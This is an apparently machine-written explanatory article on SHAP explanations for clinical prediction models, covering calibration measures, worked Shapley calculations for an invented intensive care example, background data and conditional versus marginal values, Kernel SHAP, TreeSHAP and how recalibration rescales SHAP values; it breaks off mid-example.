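# SHAP explanations in clinical prediction models: meaning, reliability and reporting with calibration

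## Clinical risk models, calibration and SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. Medical researchers use it to explain clinical risk models, which are formulas or algorithms that use a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition or will develop one. These characteristics, such as age, a blood test result, a scan measurement or a past diagnosis, are called predictors, or features in machine-learning papers. A SHAP explanation might attribute part of a patient's high predicted risk of death to her age and part to her kidney function. It does not show whether the predicted risk is accurate, which medical statisticians check with other tools.

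### From a probability to a decision

The ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery, which helps the surgeon choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as the usual threshold at or above which women become candidates for the extensive operation. The threshold reflects a judgement about harm. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, so a surgeon who acts at 10% accepts up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds between 5% and 40% reasonable, which correspond to accepting up to 19 and 1.5 such operations per cancer, respectively.

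In a validation study of 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the 10% threshold selected 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. The other 20 women with cancer fell below the threshold. Using the threshold this way relies on calibration, meaning that about 10% of women with a predicted risk of 10% have cancer. If a model halved every risk, a woman whose true risk was 18% would get a prediction of 9% and miss the extensive operation.

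The traditional form of such a model is a regression equation. Janse, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts*, set out the version for a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Each x is a predictor and each b is a coefficient estimated from data. The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the risk. If the coefficient for age is 0.05 per year, ten more years add 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. In this simple form, these changes are the same whatever the patient's other values are. Anyone with a calculator can work through every step of a prediction.

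Many machine-learning models lack that convenience. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no splits, and a small one is easy to read. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages them, while gradient boosting adds them up, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used US survey data to build a model of death over twenty years of follow-up. It has 6,765 trees, each up to four splits deep. Blood pressure can enter such a model in hundreds of places, with a different cut-off each time and different splits above it. Neural networks are no easier to read. They pass the predictors through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions, so no single weight describes how blood pressure affects the prediction. Some risk models stack several kinds of algorithm. For chronic lymphocytic leukemia,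 CLL-TIM combines 28 algorithms developed on 4,149 patients to predict severe infection or the need for treatment within two years. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Ghimpău, Timar and colleagues, 2026) cites it as proof of concept for that disease.

A short equation can also misrepresent the data, even when it is easy to read. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then made its relationship with body mass index increasingly curved. Even moderate curvature led the linear model to give weight to predictors that had nothing to do with the outcome.

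### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

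A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose a model predicts risks of death of 5%, 10% and 30% for three groups of 100 patients, and exactly 5, 10 and 30 of them die. Doubling every prediction to 10%, 20% and 60% doesn't change the patients' ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but the predicted risks are now twice the observed death rates.

| Measure | Ideal value | Original risks | Doubled risks |
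|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Deaths predicted (45 observed) | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −1.09 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| Patients at or above a 20% threshold | – | 100 | 200 |

Calibration-in-the-large compares the predicted and observed totals. The calibration intercept expresses this comparison on the log-odds scale, as the amount that must be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the totals match. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive intercept means they are too low.

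The calibration slope measures whether predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the model's log-odds. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, while a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Doubling gives a slope of 0.78 because it moves the 30% group further on the log-odds scale than the 5% group. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) report in *Calibration* that a model for obstructive coronary artery disease had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, so its predicted risks were both too high overall and too extreme.

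A calibration curve plots the observed proportion of events against the predicted risk, usually with a smoothed line, which lies on the diagonal when calibration is perfect. The curve for the doubled predictions would be well below the diagonal, at 5% observed for 10% predicted, 10% for 20% and 30% for 60%. A model that overestimates risk in the middle of the range and underestimates it at the ends can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, so only the curve will show the miscalibration.

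The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the example, giving all 300 patients the average risk of 15% would score 0.128. The doubled model scores worse than that, even though doubling the risks did not change how it ranks patients. Because the Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, a poor score does not show which one is the problem.

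When researchers tested two ten-year cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, the models had almost the same AUC (0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention and QRISK2 would select 110, as Van Calster and colleagues recount in their 2019 article. Yet calibration is the performance measure that machine-learning studies most often leave out, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

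All these measures are estimated from a limited number of patients, so they need confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. A common way to get one is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw patients from the dataset at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recompute the measure, and repeat. Van Calster and colleagues did this 1,000 times for ADNEX. The AUC was 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93), so the model ranked these women very well. The slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), which is compatible with the ideal of 1. The intercept was 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01), well above the ideal of 0, which means the predicted risks were too low. The women had 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

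Those intervals treat ADNEX as fixed and vary only the sample of women it is tested on. They don't show how different the model might have been if it had been developed on other patients. Studying that requires redeveloping the model in each bootstrap sample. Janse and colleagues recommend this procedure for estimating how far a model has overfitted its data, meaning that it has learned quirks of one sample as if they were general.

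### What SHAP adds, and how to read its plots

SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline among the predictors. The baseline is the model's average output over a set of reference patients, called the background data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. Age contributes +2 percentage points, blood pressure +4 and current medication −1, which add up to the 5-point difference. Each of these contributions is a SHAP value. SHAP calculates it by measuring how the model's expected output changes when that predictor becomes known, averaged over every order in which the predictors could become known.

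The result is a local explanation, meaning that it applies to a single patient. The 2026 article *Explainable AI needs formalization* contrasts local explanations with global ones, which give each predictor one importance score for the whole model. Researchers routinely combine local SHAP values across patients to produce a global explanation. Most SHAP figures in medical papers are one of three types of plot.

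The importance bar chart is a global summary with one bar per predictor. The *bar plot* page in SHAP's software documentation defines each bar's length as the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of that predictor's SHAP values over the patients, ignoring sign. The chart ranks predictors, but it does not show whether high blood pressure, for example, raises or lowers the predicted risk. It also understates effects that are large but rare. A predictor that shifts the predicted risk by 30 percentage points for one patient in a hundred, and for nobody else, has a mean of 0.3 percentage points, so it ranks below a predictor that shifts everyone's risk by one point.

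A beeswarm plot has a row for each predictor and shows each patient as a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows the predictor's own value, from low to high. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. In the twenty-year mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests, meaning that an abnormal result added little to most people's predicted risk but a great deal to a few people's. A bar chart of the same values does not show those tails. The rows normally follow the bar chart's order, but SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page shows how to sort them by the largest absolute SHAP value instead, which moves predictors with rare but strong effects to the top.

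A waterfall plot shows how each predictor contributes to one patient's prediction. It starts at the baseline and adds the predictors one row at a time, with red bars raising the prediction and blue bars lowering it, until it reaches the model's output. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' example, a patient from a public heart disease dataset, chest pain type lowered the predicted probability by 0.15 and the slope of one segment of the exercise electrocardiogram raised it by 0.14. All the predictors together put the prediction about 0.19 below the baseline.

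The first thing to check on a waterfall plot is its units. SHAP's *waterfall plot* page notes that the default scale is log-odds for classifiers built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package. On that scale, a contribution of +0.5 would raise a risk of 10% to about 15.5%, but a risk of 50% to about 62%.

### Where SHAP came from

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members gain by working together. It is used to determine how much each member should receive. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as what a player can be expected to add to a coalition put together at random. In a risk model, the players are the predictors, and the amount divided among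 them is the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, though other researchers had already applied Shapley values to predictive models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, a baseline plus one amount per input. They then proved that only one way of setting the amounts meets three conditions. The baseline and amounts must add up to the prediction; an absent input must get zero; and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, its amount must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes for granted a rule for what the model would predict when some inputs are unknown, and that different rules give different SHAP values.

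Lundberg and Lee also introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values for any kind of model by running it many times with different inputs hidden. This is slow, and the estimates vary with the sampling. TreeSHAP avoids both problems for tree-based models, which medical researchers often use on tabular data. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) used it to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds. XGBoost and LightGBM, two of the main packages for building such models, incorporated the code directly, so researchers could get SHAP values for a whole dataset with almost no extra work.

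### Three questions to keep apart

Calibration shows whether predicted risks are right by comparing them with what happened to patients. SHAP values can't show this because they are calculated from the model and the predictors, without the outcomes. Doubling every predicted risk also doubles the baseline and every SHAP value on the probability scale. If a correct 30% becomes a wrong 60%, the bars in the waterfall plot keep their order and still add up exactly to the prediction.

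SHAP shows what a model used to make a prediction. A large SHAP value for a blood test means that the test result moved this prediction, not that changing the result would change the patient's outcome.

A different sample of patients, a refitted model or other background data might change the ranking of features in a SHAP explanation. The SHAP documentation gives an example from a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance of a high income, and across the dataset small gains lower the prediction more than no gain does. This could be a real pattern or an artifact of one fitted model. The documentation recommends looking deeper into the data, training the model more carefully, and repeating the training on bootstrap samples.

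## Calculating a SHAP explanation for one patient

Software calculates SHAP values from what the model would predict for a patient if only some of her predictors were known. In an invented example, an intensive care model predicts a 42% risk of death for one patient from her age (A), her blood lactate (L), which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and whether she is on a ventilator (V). The table gives the model's average prediction for each possible set of known predictors.

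| Known predictors | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A | 16% |
| L | 20% |
| V | 14% |
| A and L | 30% |
| A and V | 22% |
| L and V | 28% |
| A, L and V | 42% |

The 10% is the baseline, and the SHAP values have to divide the other 32 percentage points among the three predictors. All eight figures come from the same fitted model. One way to get the 16% for age is to combine this patient's age with each background patient's lactate and ventilation status, run the model on each combination and average the results.

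### The Shapley formula

The SHAP value of predictor j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of predictors, here 3. S is a set of known predictors that does not include j, and |S| is the number of predictors in it. Σ means the sum over all such sets, including the empty one. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when the predictors in S have the patient's values and the rest are unknown. S ∪ {j} is S with j added, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when j becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the predictors in which those in S, and no others, come before j.

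Three predictors can become known in six orders. For lactate, they give these increases:

| Order | Known before lactate | Risk before | Risk after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, V | None | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| L, V, A | None | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| A, L, V | A | 16% | 30% | 14 |
| V, L, A | V | 14% | 28% | 14 |
| A, V, L | A and V | 22% | 42% | 20 |
| V, A, L | A and V | 22% | 42% | 20 |

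The increases add up to 88, and 88 / 6 = 14.67 percentage points. The formula reaches the same answer with one term per set:

φ_L = (1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 14) + (1/6 × 14) + (1/3 × 20) = 14.67

The same steps give 9.67 points for age and 7.67 for ventilation, and the three values sum to 32.

Lactate adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes last because the predictors reinforce one another in this model. Age alone adds 6 points and lactate alone adds 10, but together they add 20, so 4 points come from the combination. The Shapley value splits these extra points equally among the predictors involved. Lactate therefore gets its own 10 points, half of the 4 it shares with age, half of the 4 it shares with ventilation, and a third of the 2 that appear only when all three are known, which again makes 14.67. A waterfall plot would show a single bar of this length, without indicating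 that almost a third of it comes from combinations.

### Why this division and no other

There are many ways to divide 32 points into three parts. The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only one with four properties, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, restate for predictions:

- **Efficiency:** The SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
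- **Symmetry:** Two predictors that make the same difference to every set of other predictors have the same SHAP value.
- **Null player:** A predictor that makes no difference to any set has a SHAP value of zero.
- **Additivity:** If a model's output is the sum of several smaller models' outputs, a predictor's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the smaller models.

Additivity has a practical use, because it lets software explain each tree in a gradient-boosted model separately and add the results.

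A simpler method is likely to break the symmetry property. An earlier technique for trees, the Saabas method, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the predictor at that split, so it considers the predictors in only one order. Lundberg and colleagues tested it in 2018 on a small tree in which fever and cough together raise a risk score from an average of 20 to 80, while either one alone has no effect. The Saabas method gave more of the 60 points to whichever symptom came lower in the tree. SHAP gives 30 to each, which was also the most common answer when the researchers asked 34 people to divide the points.

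These properties do not determine how to fill in the table of values for known sets, and four choices affect that.

### Which background data

Changing the background patients can change the baseline and a patient's SHAP values without changing the model or its prediction. Suppose the intensive care researchers replace their background data with patients who are all on ventilators but have the same mix of ages and lactate levels as before. The baseline becomes 14%, the figure for V in the first table. Ventilation no longer distinguishes this patient from the background patients, so its SHAP value falls from 7.67 to 0. Her prediction is still 42%, but the SHAP value for age rises from 9.67 to 11 and the value for lactate from 14.67 to 17.

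A SHAP value can even change sign when the background data change. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent predictors, a predictor's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background average. If the coefficient for age is 0.05 per year on the log-odds scale, a 70-year-old's age has a SHAP value of +1.0 against a background with an average age of 50, and −0.25 against one with an average age of 75. Both values are correct, but the first compares the patient with a middle-aged population and the second with patients on a geriatric ward.

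The choice of background should therefore depend on the comparison readers care about. An intensive care doctor probably wants to know why this patient's risk differs from that of other patients in the unit, so the background should consist of patients from that unit. Some methods use a single reference instead, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the population average and a row of zeros among the common choices. A row of zeros makes little sense for clinical data, since it would describe a patient whose age and blood pressure are both zero.

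Researchers often use a small sample of the background data to save time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used 100 background rows because SHAP's official tutorials commonly do. If the standard deviation of predicted risks is 15 percentage points, a baseline calculated from 100 randomly chosen patients has a standard error of 1.5 points. Another shortcut is to summarise the background as a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues point out that this defines a different reference population, so the resulting SHAP values measure something slightly different rather than just estimating the original values less precisely.

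### How to fill in unknown predictors

Suppose the software knows that a patient is on a ventilator but has to treat her lactate as unknown. It could draw lactate values from all background patients, or only from those who are also on ventilators. The first approach fills in unknown predictors independently of the known ones and gives marginal values, which some papers call interventional. The second keeps them in line with the known predictors and gives conditional, or observational, values:

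Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, E is an average over background patients, x_S contains this patient's values for the known predictors, and X_rest contains the background patients' values for the others. The vertical bar means "among patients who match her on the known predictors". The two versions generally agree only when the predictors are independent, which clinical predictors rarely are.

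*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two predictors that always have the same value. In a clinical version, the predictors are ventilation and sedation. Half of the background patients have both, and the other half have neither. The model ignores sedation and predicts 30% for anyone on a ventilator and 10% for everyone else, so the baseline is 20%. The table explains the prediction for a patient who is both ventilated and sedated.

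| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 20% | 20% |
| Ventilation known | 30% | 30% |
| Sedation known | 20% | 30% |
| Both known | 30% | 30% |
| SHAP value, ventilation | +10 | +5 |
| SHAP value, sedation | 0 | +5 |

Under the conditional approach, knowing that the patient is sedated means knowing that she is on a ventilator, which raises the expected prediction to 30%. Sedation therefore gets half the credit, even though the model never uses it. The null player property still holds because it applies only to features that never change the value function, and sedation does change it in the conditional column.

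Janzing and colleagues consider this a flaw because a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships among the patient's real characteristics. To measure the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set it to the patient's value and leave the other inputs with their usual distribution, as in an experiment. This procedure gives exactly the marginal formula. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right quantity and that attempts to improve it make the explanations worse.

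Aas and colleagues made one of those attempts, starting from the conditional definition, under which v(S) is the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the predictors in S. In their view, real data almost never meet the independence assumption. In their simulations with a linear model and normally distributed predictors, the standard method was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They also explained a model of mortgage default, sorting its 28 predictors into groups of related ones. For one customer, the group that lowered the predicted risk most under the standard method raised it most under theirs.

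The two sides' simulations can't settle the dispute, because each side's method was more accurate when judged by that side's own definition of the correct value. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy as closeness to the conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error against the marginal value, which is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average.

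A stronger argument against marginal values is that they can depend on patients who do not exist. Filling in sedation independently of ventilation creates patients who are ventilated but not sedated, and the data contain none. Suppose a model predicts 90% for these patients because nothing in training corrected it. It predicts 10% for patients who are sedated but not ventilated, and the same 30% and 10% as before for real patients. The marginal SHAP values for the sedated, ventilated patient become +25 for ventilation and −15 for sedation. Sedation appears to have substantially lowered her predicted risk, but only because of the 90% prediction for an impossible patient. The conditional values are still +5 and +5.

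Conditional values also have a weakness, because they are the same for any two models that agree on all real patients. In this example, a model that uses only ventilation and a model that uses only sedation would have the same conditional explanation. Someone checking a hospital's software could not learn from that explanation which of the two inputs it relies on.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal values were zero, but its conditional values were not, because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other predictors. They also simulated a drug response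 that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Conditional values share credit among correlated predictors, which helps when the aim is to find candidates for further research. For explaining the model itself, Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values.

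A waterfall plot for one patient explains a model, so marginal values are usually the better choice. They are also easier to calculate, because conditional values require an estimate of how the unknown predictors are distributed for every possible set of known ones. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, describe two ways to estimate these distributions for brain scan measurements. Analysts can assume that the predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution, or they can give more weight to people who resemble the patient on the known predictors. The second method works best when no more than about three predictors are known, because few people closely match a patient on many measurements.

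When predictors are strongly correlated, Aas and colleagues suggest adding up their SHAP values and showing one bar for the group. In the ventilation and sedation example, the total is +10 under either approach because the group contains every predictor. In larger models, the two approaches can still give different totals, as they did for the mortgage customer.

### Log-odds or probability

When a model adds up its predictors' contributions on the log-odds scale, SHAP can explain either the log-odds or the resulting probability. Explaining the log-odds matches how the model combines its predictors, but SHAP values for the probability add up to the risk that a clinician sees.

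Most of the reinforcement in the intensive care example comes from the nonlinear conversion between log-odds and probability. If the background were a single reference patient, each risk in the table could be converted directly to log-odds. Lactate would then add between 0.81 and 0.94 to the log-odds, depending on the order in which features are added, compared with 10 to 20 percentage points on the probability scale.

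The predictor that matters most can also differ between the two scales. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) derived formulas for a model with two independent, normally distributed predictors and found that the scales can differ in the baseline, the sign of a SHAP value and the top-ranked predictor. For example, suppose a model starts from log-odds of −2. High lactate adds 2, low lactate subtracts 2, and intermediate lactate changes nothing. Each year of age above 60 adds 0.05. In the background data, everyone is 60, half have high lactate and half have low lactate. The patient is 70 and has intermediate lactate.

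| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | 25.9% |
| SHAP value, age | +0.5 | +6.5 points |
| SHAP value, lactate | 0 | −14.2 points |
| Prediction | −1.5 | 18.2% |

On the log-odds scale, her lactate is exactly average and contributes nothing, so age accounts for her entire difference from the baseline. On the probability scale, lactate is the most important predictor. The background patients have risks of 50% and 1.8%, which average 25.9%, well above the 11.9% that corresponds to their average log-odds of −2. Knowing that her lactate is intermediate rules out the high-risk half, which lowers the expected risk considerably. Her prediction is therefore above the baseline on the log-odds scale but below it on the probability scale. Clinical datasets often have this shape, with many low-risk patients and a few high-risk patients who raise the average.

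A log-odds explanation therefore can't be converted into percentage points one bar at a time. The software has to repeat the calculation on the probability scale. Aas and colleagues note a drawback of that scale: the baseline plus some of the SHAP values can fall below 0 or above 1, even though the full total never does. They also concede that log-odds are hard to interpret, and call the choice more practical than mathematical. Percentage points are easier to understand in a bedside explanation. Log-odds suit work on the model itself, partly because recalibration with an intercept and slope multiplies all the log-odds SHAP values by the same number.

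A model's output can also be a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the risk exceeds 10%. Kumar and Chandran show that SHAP values for such a decision jump at the threshold. If 30% of background patients exceed the threshold, the SHAP values add up to +0.7 for a patient with a 10.1% risk and −0.3 for a patient with a 9.9% risk. Two almost identical patients would have very different explanations, which is a good reason to explain the risk rather than the decision.

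### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every set of predictors, and the number of sets doubles with each new predictor. Three predictors form 8 sets, 10 form 1,024 and 20 form more than a million. With 100 background patients, an exact marginal calculation for 20 predictors would take about 105 million model runs for a single patient.

Kernel SHAP reduces the work by sampling sets. For each sampled set, it gives the patient's known values to every background patient, runs the model on these combinations and averages the outputs to estimate v(S). It then fits a linear regression in which the outcome is v(S) and the inputs are ones and zeros showing which predictors were known. The regression coefficients are the SHAP values. For this to work, each set needs a particular weight, known as the Shapley kernel:

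weight(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of different sets of size |S|. With 10 predictors, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of 0.0014, 70 times smaller. Sampling therefore concentrates on very small and very large sets. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the explanation to start at the baseline and the SHAP values to add up from there to the prediction. In the intensive care example, the regression on all eight sets returns exactly 9.67, 14.67 and 7.67.

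Even with sampling, the model runs take time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 people from a dataset with 10 predictors, using 100 background rows and 1,024 sets per person.

Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness, the choice of predictor sets and the choice of background patients. With 10 or fewer predictors, software can evaluate every set, which removes the first source. The second remains whenever the background is a random sample, and Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same model and person can change even the top-ranked predictor. Sampling more sets does not reduce the variation caused by different background samples.

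### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling sets. The original version, which this section calls tree traversal, follows the patient down each tree. It takes the patient's branch when a split uses a known predictor. If the predictor is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training patients who went down each.

In this example, a single tree is built on 1,000 patients. It first separates the 200 with high lactate from the other 800, whose predicted risk is 5%. It then splits the 200 by ventilation, predicting a risk of 50% for the 120 on ventilators and 25% for the 80 who are not. Another 180 patients on ventilators are among the 800 with lower lactate, for a total of 300. The table shows three ways to explain the 50% prediction for a ventilated patient with high lactate.

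| | Marginal | Conditional | Tree traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Lactate known | 32.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Ventilation known | 14% | 23% | 14% |
| Both known | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP value, lactate | +28.25 | +27.5 | +32 |
| SHAP value, ventilation | +9.75 | +10.5 | +6 |

When only lactate is known, tree traversal uses the proportion of high-lactate patients who are on ventilators, 60%, which matches the conditional value. When only ventilation is known, it uses the proportion of all patients who have high lactate, 20%, which matches the marginal value. It therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the order of the splits. Both resulting SHAP values lie outside the range of the other two methods. In one of Aas and colleagues' simulations, with 10 predictors, tree traversal was no closer to the true conditional values than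 standard Kernel SHAP. The average errors were 1.181 and 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method.

A later version, which Lundberg and colleagues described in 2019, uses background patients instead. It sends the patient and one background patient down each tree together, calculates exact SHAP values for that comparison and averages the results over the background, which gives marginal values. It can also explain probabilities from a model that adds up its trees on the log-odds scale, which tree traversal cannot do exactly. In 2019 tree traversal was the software's default and the background version was an option. "TreeSHAP" can therefore refer to either calculation, and the two can give different values for the same patient.

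Both versions are fast because they do not work through the sets one by one. Tree traversal goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each leaf. Its computing time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of leaves per tree and D is the maximum depth. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, that is about 100 million basic steps, and the number of predictors has little effect. Checking every set would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where M is the number of predictors. The time for the background version grows with T × R × L, where R is the number of background patients, which Lundberg and colleagues set at 200. For their kidney disease dataset, they estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce SHAP values with little random error.

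Tree traversal involves no randomness, so it returns the same SHAP values every time for a given model. The background version does too if the background patients stay the same, but a new random sample of them will change the results. With either version, refitting the model on other patients can change the splits and therefore v(S) for every set.

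## Checking calibration before reading the explanation

SHAP values cannot show whether a predicted risk is wrong, because software calculates them without the patients' outcomes. If researchers relabelled every death in their test data as a survival and every survival as a death, the model's measured calibration would get much worse, but its SHAP values would stay the same and still add up to the prediction.

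SHAP ranks a model's predictors even when the model discriminates poorly. Gültürk and Genç (2026), in *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, tried to predict from blood counts whether a woman's tumour was high-grade, meaning that its cells looked very abnormal. In 224 women, their main model had an AUC of 0.533 (0.443 to 0.621), which is compatible with chance. A tree model built on the same measurements still produced an orderly SHAP ranking, led by the ratio between eosinophils and lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell, with a mean absolute SHAP of 0.425 on the log-odds scale. Gültürk and Genç note that a reader could not tell this ranking from one produced by a model that discriminates well.

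### How logistic recalibration changes SHAP values

Logistic recalibration is a simple way to repair wrong risks. Analysts take patients who played no part in developing the model and fit a logistic regression of their outcomes on the model's log-odds. The regression gives two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here b is the calibration slope. The number a usually differs a little from the calibration intercept, because the intercept is estimated with the slope fixed at 1. Machine-learning papers often call this procedure Platt scaling.

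The effect on SHAP follows from the value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the predictors in S are known. An average of a + b × f is a plus b times the average of f, so for every set S:

new v(S) = a + b × v(S)

When predictor j becomes known, the change in the new value function is

[a + b × v(S ∪ {j})] − [a + b × v(S)] = b × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The a cancels. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these changes, so each one is multiplied by b:

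new φⱼ = b × φⱼ

new baseline = a + b × old baseline

This holds for both marginal and conditional SHAP values, provided the model's output is on the log-odds scale and the background data stay the same. If b is positive, every SHAP value keeps its sign and rank, and the mean absolute SHAP values in a bar chart also keep their ranking.

Suppose an intensive care model predicts a 60% risk of death for a patient, and validation shows that its risks are too high and too extreme. Recalibration gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.6.

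| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (log-odds) | −2.2 | −1.82 |
| SHAP value, lactate | +1.2 | +0.72 |
| SHAP value, age | +0.8 | +0.48 |
| SHAP value, ventilation | +0.6 | +0.36 |
| Prediction (log-odds) | +0.4 | −0.26 |
| Predicted risk | 60% | 44% |

Lactate accounts for 46% of the distance from the baseline in both columns. If doctors offer a treatment at a risk of 50% or more, recalibration changes the decision for this patient, but the two waterfall plots would differ only in the numbers on the axis.

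Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, used CatBoost, a gradient-boosting package, to predict which emergency patients would need admission. They tested the model on 183,789 visits from a later year. Its AUC was 0.870, but its calibration intercept was −0.69, so it overestimated the chance of admission. Logistic recalibration with a = −0.74 and b = 1.10 moved the intercept to 0.02 and reduced the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.134.

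One of their waterfall plots explains an 85% prediction for a 79-year-old with low oxygen saturation and shortness of breath. Recalibrating with those coefficients lowers the prediction to 77%. Each log-odds SHAP value grows by 10%, but the risk still falls because the baseline drops by more than the SHAP values rise in total. A patient with a raw prediction of 50%, the model's threshold for an alert, has a recalibrated risk of 32%.

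### Where the simple rule fails

Isotonic recalibration replaces the straight line with a step function. It sorts patients by predicted risk, groups neighbours so that the observed proportion of events never falls from one group to the next, and assigns each patient the proportion in their group. This can correct miscalibration of almost any shape, but no single b applies to the whole range. A predictor changes a patient's recalibrated risk only if it moves the patient into another group, and the change is then large.

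In a hypothetical case, a model has two predictors and SHAP uses a single reference patient as the background. Isotonic recalibration changes all risks below 20% to 5% and those between 20% and 40% to 15%.

| Known predictors | Old risk | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Lactate | 14% | 5% |
| Age | 10% | 5% |
| Lactate and age | 27% | 15% |

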